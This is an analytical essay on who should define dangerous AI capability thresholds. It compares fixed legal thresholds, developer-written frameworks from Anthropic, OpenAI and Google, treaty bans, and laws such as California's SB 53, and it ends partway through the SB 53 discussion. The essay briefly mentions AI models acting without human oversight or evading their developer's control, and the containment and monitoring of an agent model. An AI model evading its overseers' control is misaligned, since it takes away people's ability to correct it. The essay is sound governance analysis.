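# Who defines a dangerous AI capability: fixed legal thresholds, developer-set thresholds and bans defined by states

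## The parts of a dangerous-capability rule and who can write them

A dangerous-capability rule requires an AI developer to take precautions once one of its models can do a specified dangerous thing, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The precautions range from tightening security around the model to halting its development completely. These rules cover frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They appear in statutes, agency regulations and safety frameworks, the documents in which developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish what they will do as their models grow more capable. Each rule has a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the precautions are required. A legislature can write the threshold into law as a minimum for every developer, a regulator can set and revise it, or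 each developer can write its own.

Developers adopted capability thresholds before regulators did. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, counted three companies with published policies by mid-2024, when no regulator had yet used such a threshold. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories undertake to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they arrived at them (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Legislators have since begun to require such frameworks, including in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

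### Six parts

A dangerous-capability rule has six parts, and a different person can write each, so whether the law or the developer sets the rule is better asked about each part separately. The table lists the parts for an invented rule about biological weapons, with the Seoul commitments alongside.

| Part | In the invented rule | In the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope trigger: which models or companies the rule covers | Models above a stated amount of training compute | Signatories' frontier models, which the text defines in words |
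| Harm to be prevented | Mass casualties from a biological attack | "Severe risks", for each company to specify |
| Capability threshold | Substantial help to a novice in making a known weapon | Each company writes its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
| Test | A trial of novices with and without the model | Each company chooses, with outside evaluators as appropriate |
| Decision that the threshold is crossed | A named person or body compares the result with the threshold | Each company assesses its own models |
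| Consequence | No release without specified safeguards | No development or deployment if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold |

The Seoul text is firmest about the consequence and leaves nearly all the intermediate parts of the rule to the companies. The EU AI Act, as summarized by Koessler and colleagues, instead sets a numerical threshold for scope and lists the duties of anyone who exceeds it: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. It does not specify how capable a model must be in a dangerous area, such as biological weapons, before a particular safeguard is required.

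The scope trigger causes a lot of confusion because people also call it a threshold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Their example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a threshold selects developers to watch, some of whom may have harmless models, and it can miss developers with dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a system with specialised training data that scores poorly on general benchmarks but has a dangerous ability in one field.

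The test and the decision get less attention than they deserve. A threshold such as "substantial help to a novice" cannot be applied until somebody has chosen the novices, the tasks and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities. Somebody then has to judge whether the result shows that the model has crossed the threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists how to determine this as an open question. The evidence is often inconclusive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers that announced in 2025 that they could not rule out a crossing and added safeguards as a precaution. A rule that requires safeguards until the developer has ruled out a crossing would have required them for those models, while a rule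 that requires them only once someone has shown a crossing would not, even with the same evidence and the same capability threshold.

### One model under three versions of the rule

In this example, everything in the invented rule stays the same except who writes the capability threshold. A developer has trained a new model and runs the trial. Novices with only an internet search complete 20 per cent of the steps in a harmless stand-in for weapons work, and novices with the model complete 32 per cent, a gain of twelve percentage points. Whether that gain counts as substantial help depends on how the threshold is written.

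Suppose the legislature set the threshold at fifteen points three years ago. The model scores below it, so it is released without special safeguards. The developer knew the number before training began, which helped it plan. But the legislators took the number from the research public at the time, which covered much older models, and changing it requires another act. Bommasani and colleagues ask lawmakers to provide in advance for updating the value and for replacing the metric if it stops measuring what it should. The main chance to object is in the months before the vote, when companies, scientists and voters can all lobby. Afterwards, the developer can dispute in court how the number applies to its model, and a worried biologist can campaign for an amendment.

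Now suppose the legislature wrote only "substantial help" and left an agency to set the number. The agency began at fifteen points. Last spring it cut the figure to ten, after reading confidential trial results from two other developers and talking to the intelligence services. The same model is now over the threshold and needs safeguards. The change took months, and outsiders could comment on the draft. In most legal systems, a company that thinks the agency exceeded its powers can challenge it in court. People who think the agency was too lax can sometimes do so too, though they often find it harder to establish a right to sue.

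In the last version, the statute requires the developer to publish its own threshold and follow it. The company wrote "a significant increase in a novice's chance of causing mass casualties", and an internal committee must decide whether twelve points counts as significant. It could decide either way. The committee has better evidence than anyone else, since its members know how hard their colleagues pushed the model and what the failed attempts looked like, but they also have a launch date to meet. If the statute lets the company revise its document at will, the company can reword the threshold after seeing the result. Koessler and colleagues want limits set in advance to prevent this kind of reasoning in hindsight. Outsiders can complain in public. A regulator can check whether the company followed its document, but can't rule on whether the document was good enough unless the legislature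 required it to be adequate.

If the developer still runs the trial, however, a legislature that fixes the threshold but not the test leaves the developer some control over whether a model crosses it. If the developer recruits slightly better-educated novices for the group without the model, or puts less work into the model's prompts and tools, the result might fall from twelve points to eight. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that drawing out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation, can raise measured capability significantly, and that a developer's own staff are usually the best at it.

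### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

So far the number in dispute has been a level of ability, which matters because of the harm it could lead to. A risk threshold instead states how much expected harm, or what probability of harm, is too much. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap how much a model may raise the yearly probability of a successful biological attack.

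They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to harm. The company uses this map to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards reduce it. That level becomes the capability threshold, which evaluators test against day to day.

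Some invented arithmetic shows what the middle step demands. Let *L* be the acceptable number of extra successful attacks per year, *N* the number of people per year who would try with the model's help, *f* the fraction of those attempts at misuse that the safeguards defeat, and *d* the amount by which the model raises one person's chance of success. The rule is then

*N* × (1 − *f*) × *d* ≤ *L*.

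With *L* at one in 1,000, *N* at 50 and no safeguards, *d* can be at most two in 100,000. If safeguards defeat 99 of every 100 attempts, *d* can rise to two in 1,000. No trial with a few dozen novices can detect changes that small in the chance of a completed attack, so evaluators measure progress on intermediate steps and use the risk model to estimate that chance from the results. Because the quality of the safeguards can change the permitted ability a hundredfold, a capability threshold makes little sense apart from its consequence. The developer also does not know *N*. Koessler and colleagues observe that governments have the intelligence about malicious actors while companies have the knowledge about models, so neither can complete the inequality alone.

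They would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve, partly because there is little data from past incidents and companies that must stay under a limit have an incentive to produce low estimates. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds permits more risk than its stated limit and keep the threshold anyway, because it has good grounds to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits. This is a sensible allowance for bad data, but it also gives companies a lot of room to exceed their stated limits.

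They are more definite about who should write the limit, calling regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". The argument is that whoever sets *L* puts a value on human lives and decides how cautious to be under deep uncertainty, on behalf of people who will never be the company's customers. Companies already make that choice implicitly each time they release a model. Expertise does not settle it, and regulators in older industries have set very different limits. In the survey figures that Koessler and colleagues report, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposals to involve the public directly, for instance through panels of the different groups affected.

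The regulator could define the harm and the acceptable level of it, and the developer could then derive the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues like the flexibility of this arrangement, since companies stay free to find cheaper or better safeguards. The drawback is that the regulator has to check each company's risk model case by case and may end up making its own estimates.

A limit on added risk also needs a baseline from which to measure the addition. If developers may count their competitors' models as part of the existing risk, each can point to the others' models and call its own contribution small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines.

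Companies have not followed the recommendation very far. Bengio and colleagues report that company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. OpenAI does define severe harm, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only partial credit, because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

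### Deciding in advance or case by case

Lawyers would call "fifteen points" a rule and "substantial help" a standard. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content when someone applies it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person must guess what the standard requires and each judge must work it out again.

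The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on how often it will be applied. Suppose a rule takes effort *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard takes *S* to write and *s* each time. The rule takes less total effort once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). Drivers consult a speed limit millions of times a day, so the effort saved in applying it quickly exceeds the effort of choosing a number. A capability threshold for biological weapons applies to perhaps dozens of models a year, from a small group of developers, so a standard looks better on frequency alone.

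Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires, which the count doesn't capture. Letting a court define a standard after the event works tolerably for car accidents, because the ruling can guide later cases and compensation is meaningful. It works poorly for an epidemic, where a ruling on what "substantial help" meant would come after the harm. Someone therefore has to define the term before release, even if the rule applies only forty times a year.

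Developer-written thresholds don't fit neatly into Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. The legislature enacts a standard that requires a suitable threshold, and the developer turns it into something like a rule before acting. Kaplow's distinction concerns when the content of a law is set, not who sets it, so it doesn't address the risk that a developer could set a threshold in advance that serves its own interests.

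Schuett and colleagues use "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards, and they choose between rules and principles for each requirement rather than for a whole regulatory regime. They first ask how specific a requirement should be at most. That depends on how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far companies' incentives match the regulator's aims. They then add the question of who should fill in the detail, which depends on expertise, how often the text will need changing, incentives, and whether those who delegate the work can supervise those who do it.

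In 2024 they recommended keeping capability thresholds abstract for the time being, because experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which capabilities and companies held most of the knowledge needed to write the details. They proposed that the law require companies to have a policy at least as specific as the Seoul commitments, and that regulators concentrate on overseeing what companies put in it. More detailed rules would likely come later.

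Their own questions lead to conflicting answers here, as they know. They explicitly assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Under their framework, that is a reason for either specific rules or considerable oversight, and they choose oversight. Their advice therefore depends on a regulator with enough staff and access to tell a company that its threshold is too high, and they call for building that capacity urgently. If a legislature enacts the abstract duty without funding the oversight, it adopts only the part of the advice that burdens developers least.

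It is hard to say whether experience has supported the abstract approach. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and fragmented. That is evidence against the hope that developers would converge if left alone, but two years is a short trial, and the finding concerns the companies' documents. Their practice may be better or worse.

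### The same choice between states

Governments at Seoul took on a task similar to the companies'. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. A second question arises if states go further and ban something outright, but the text leaves each state to define a key term. That drafting choice arises in proposals to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that would outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, as it did in older treaties on weapons and other matters.

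A ban defined by states has almost the same structure, with states in place of developers, a treaty in place of the statute, and a court or treaty body, where one exists, in place of the regulator. Like developers, states are bound by the rule, know the most about their own programmes and may gain from a narrow definition. One can still ask separately who writes the scope, the harm, the definition, the test, the finding of a breach and the consequence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that campaigners for a Global Call for AI Red Lines want "clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks", but each state could adopt a clear and verifiable threshold that differs from every other state's.

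A categorical ban agreed by treaty differs from an ordinary capability rule in two ways. First, it permits no weighing of benefits against harms once something falls within its definition, so it relies on that definition where an ordinary rule can also rely on safeguards and graded consequences. If a regulator sets a capability threshold too low, a developer may install some safeguards it did not need. If the drafters of a ban define its object too broadly, they prohibit useful things altogether, and if they define it too narrowly, the dangerous thing continues under another name. Second, a treaty normally binds only the states that join, whereas a legislature can impose a threshold on a developer that objects to it. Negotiators may therefore leave a term open because some states would not sign a text that closed it, rather than for reasons of expertise or cost.

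## Thresholds written by developers

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer with one in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their thresholds. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May 2026 to cover its new legal duties, but still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

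### From a named ability to a safeguard

Under its framework, OpenAI first decides which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, evaluators can measure it, people could not already do the same harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas OpenAI tracks are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped a further category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for it.

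For each area, OpenAI staff write a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to do what harm, and derive two thresholds from it. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. Staff then build or borrow evaluations to check whether a model is near either threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

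Anthropic used to work in a similar way, with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that listed the controls for each level. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for an argument that the risk is low. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. At Google, an internal "governance function" reviews the remaining risk before an external release. In all three companies, the people who make the final decision work for the developer.

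### The three sets of thresholds

The table gives the current thresholds in the three areas where the frameworks overlap most. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. "Uplift" is the help a model gives beyond what someone could manage without it.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use catastrophic weapons. Higher: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel ones | High: help that enables novices "to create known biological or chemical threats". Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people | Gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe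 scale" |
| Cyber | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, without human help, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI helps to "double the rate of progress" | High: like giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: fully automated AI research | Lower: use of the model leaves AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Higher: can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" |

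The companies could easily disagree about whether a given model had crossed the biology threshold, even with the same trial results, although the three versions in the biology row look similar.

OpenAI's threshold describes an ability, while Google's describes expected harm. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a known weapon by one in a thousand. OpenAI's staff have to decide whether that is meaningful help. Google's staff also have to estimate how many people would try and how much damage a successful attack would do. If five people a year would try, the model adds 0.005 successful attacks a year; if 500 would, it adds one every two years. The same model could therefore fall on either side of Google's threshold. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but it depends on how many people would try, which developers do not know. Anthropic's lower threshold falls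 between the two, since it describes the help a model gives but also requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. Anthropic compares against the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons, but gives no date for its lower threshold. In the invented trial from the previous section, novices completed 20 per cent of the steps with internet search and 32 per cent with the new model. If a third group had completed 27 per cent with a 2023 model, the new model's gain would be twelve percentage points over internet search but only five over the 2023 model. One advantage of a fixed past date is that it keeps competitors' latest models out of the comparison.

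None of these definitions names a test or a passing score. Anthropic's first policy specified its evaluations in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of the threshold. It made the change because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, but these may rest on expert opinion as well as test results. If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response can include moving the alert threshold.

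Leaving the tests unspecified makes sense when they go out of date in months, but it makes the decision a matter of judgement. Anthropic has acknowledged that its lower biological threshold is hard to judge with confidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) also wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

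### What happened as models came close

In 2025 developers took the precaution of treating some models as if they had crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower biological threshold. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These are good examples of frameworks working as intended, because both companies had promised safeguards in advance and applied them before anyone had proved the danger.

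Anthropic also changed the safeguards it had promised. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would make this more likely than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threat analysis or the release date prompted the change.

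In an earlier case, in 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses. One set of evaluations was three days late, and the company responded by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It had also promised to test early enough to leave a sixfold margin in scale before a model reached a threshold. It found that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this, and dropped the figure because nobody could predict such margins reliably. Both changes probably made the policy more realistic, and they also made it easier to comply with.

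Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed far more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

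The rewrite also dropped the cyber category. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, without attaching a fixed set of safeguards, so Anthropic removed a category that could have held a threshold later, but no working threshold. The company wants the policy to cover only the catastrophic risks it "prioritize[s] most" and handles other concerns elsewhere, such as in its rules for users. OpenAI and Google both kept cyber thresholds, and within six months one of them had a model that might have reached its highest cyber threshold.

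On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It restricted Astra's network access, strengthened protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. A year earlier, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

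This may not have been the halt that the framework calls for. The framework requires OpenAI to stop development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the company paused only part of the work while it put stricter controls in place. One defence is that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached", and another is that the new controls were the specification. On a stricter reading, a company should not be able to write the missing standard and satisfy it in the same week. The framework doesn't settle the matter, and OpenAI is the one that interprets it. In a second post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary and said that it had made work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

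Google made its framework stricter in at least one respect with version 3.1, which added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed these levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

### Twice as fast as what?

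Defining a threshold takes a lot of work once a model is near it, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, in a way that seems likely to accelerate progress further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. A doubled year would then need a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold, rather than 18-fold, because the gains multiply.

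Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach because twice the effort brings less than twice the progress. Version 3.1 excluded that reading in April. In July, version 3.4 addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, but AI's help kept it steady. AI would then have doubled progress relative to what would have happened without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because there may be no reason to expect the trend to speed up. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

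The next Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the Risk Report's own figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's wider study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence and thought the threshold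 had been crossed. Because the plausible range extends well to either side of two, the measurements can't establish whether it was.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, in a filing for its stock-market listing. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on its expectations for future models, which the policy allows it to consider. Zinner understands why a company would act on forecasts, since the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmarks show it. But Zinner objects that the public has been told the decision without the forecasts behind it, some of which Anthropic withheld because it considered them useful to competitors.

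Anthropic made this declaration while it was courting investors, which is evidence against the simplest conflict-of-interest argument, that a developer will never admit to crossing a threshold. But Anthropic had also reduced the consequences of admitting it. Once the threshold is crossed, the current policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, better testing and outside review of the Risk Report. It requires a delay only in certain circumstances, which depend on what competitors are doing.

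In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's models may speed up its research less than Anthropic's models speed up Anthropic's. But the companies' thresholds also differ. Google's lower research threshold depends on whether a model "has been used" to accelerate progress, whereas a forecast can be enough to meet Anthropic's. Without a shared definition, the two announcements don't show which company is nearer to automating its research.

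### Clauses about competitors

Each framework makes some of its safeguards depend on what other developers do. In April 2025, the news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) highlighted a new provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

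Under Google's ordinary procedure, reviewers judging whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable may consider what other public models can do and how well protected those models are. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI when it decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it can take competitors' models into account when deciding how to respond.

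The reasoning is sound for a single release. An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards can switch to an equally capable model with weaker ones, so the safeguards prevent few attacks. But if every developer reasons this way, the weakest safeguards on the market become an argument for weakening the rest. Each additional poorly guarded model also adds a little risk, because it gives attackers another model to try.

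Anthropic has also made commitments that can raise its standards. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. The most likely situation lies between these two, with some competitors close behind and careless. Anthropic then has no fixed duty to delay, but says it would still strongly consider pausing. When it relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the Risk Report.

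### Two surveys of the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records whether the frameworks published by twelve companies contain certain elements. Nine have capability thresholds, eight describe conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Procedural provisions are thus more common than ones that would oblige a company to stop. But METR counts only whether a clause exists, so a firm promise to halt counts the same as a vague one.

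*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas, as the companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept.

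A developer could fairly object that the scores depend on the weights and that they rate a document rather than a company's conduct. The lack of a stated risk tolerance is harder to excuse, even with so little data from past incidents. A company can say how many expected deaths it would accept even if it can't measure precisely how close it is to that number. Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since the study, so their scores may be out of date.

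### Why developers might still be the right authors

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that some thresholds can't be written or applied without what developers know. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the gap between doubling research output and doubling progress by studying its public models. METR needed non-public data to check the company's estimate. Google argues that outsiders may work harder than Google to misuse a model, but probably not to speed up Google's own AI research, so the company's internal record of progress is good evidence of what the model can do.

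Developers can also change their thresholds and safeguards quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and within six weeks it fixed an ambiguity that readers had found in version 3.0. OpenAI announced its new controls for Astra the morning after it reached its conclusion. A legislature that fixed a threshold in 2023 might well have chosen autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, which Anthropic used at the time. By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it only had to publish a new version of its policy to make the change.

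Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that companies should make safety commitments before the science is ready. The commitments take the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards are late. Karnofsky granted that the early ones would be rough, because nobody could yet say exactly which abilities mattered or how to test for them. He argued that companies should improve them through use, so that regulators would later have something tried to build on. The conditional form also helps people who disagree about the danger to agree on a plan, since a sceptic who thinks the ability will never appear expects never to have to act on the promise.

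Events have supported much of this. The 2025 safeguards were ready because the companies had promised them, and GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU drew on the companies' frameworks. The promised delay has proved the least reliable part. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to delay before the research threshold was reached, about when keeping it would have started to require sacrifices.

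Developers that set their own thresholds have a clear conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and at OpenAI, the leadership can reject its advisers' recommendation. Anthropic has done a fair amount to limit the problem. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers can embarrass Anthropic, but they can't stop a release. Anthropic can also change the policy with the board's approval and after consulting the trust.

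The companies themselves describe the other problem, which more candour would not solve: strict safeguards have limited social value if only some developers adopt them. Google recommends that a model able to automate its research teams have enough security to resist most operations by the best state hackers, but says that the whole frontier field must adopt this level of security. Anthropic gives the same reason for moving its strictest safeguards into the industry column. The reasoning is largely correct, since a stolen or unguarded model does the same damage whoever built it, but it also conveniently excuses each company from going first. Anthropic concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether their arguments are good enough. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's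 chief executive, proposed principles for legislation alongside steps that the company was taking voluntarily.

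## Laws that enforce the developer's own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The legislature defines the harm, the developer decides what level of capability would signal it, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer violates its own framework. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois the duty to have a framework begins a year later. The European Union also lets developers set their own thresholds, but a regulator can object to them.

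### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves to developers

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and then requested the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their systems and outsiders get the means to check what they publish. The legislature tried to put this into practice with SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysis calls "very light-touch". An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required independent audits from 2030 and a description of the company's tests "in specific detail". Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed.

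The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

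These figures set how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 200 people, the death toll is well above the statutory figure, but the developer, and eventually a court, still has to judge whether the risk is "material". The single-incident condition also excludes some large harms. A model that helped 40 unconnected attackers kill two people each would contribute to 80 deaths without meeting the definition.

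The definition settles whether a developer may count competitors' models as part of the existing risk, a question on which company frameworks differ. It excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's chatbot, as evidence that its model adds nothing.

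The main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of compute. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Other topics include safeguards, the decision to release a model, use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute does not require the thresholds to be measurable, or low enough to prevent the harm it defines.

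A company can change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to approve the justification. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies it covers.

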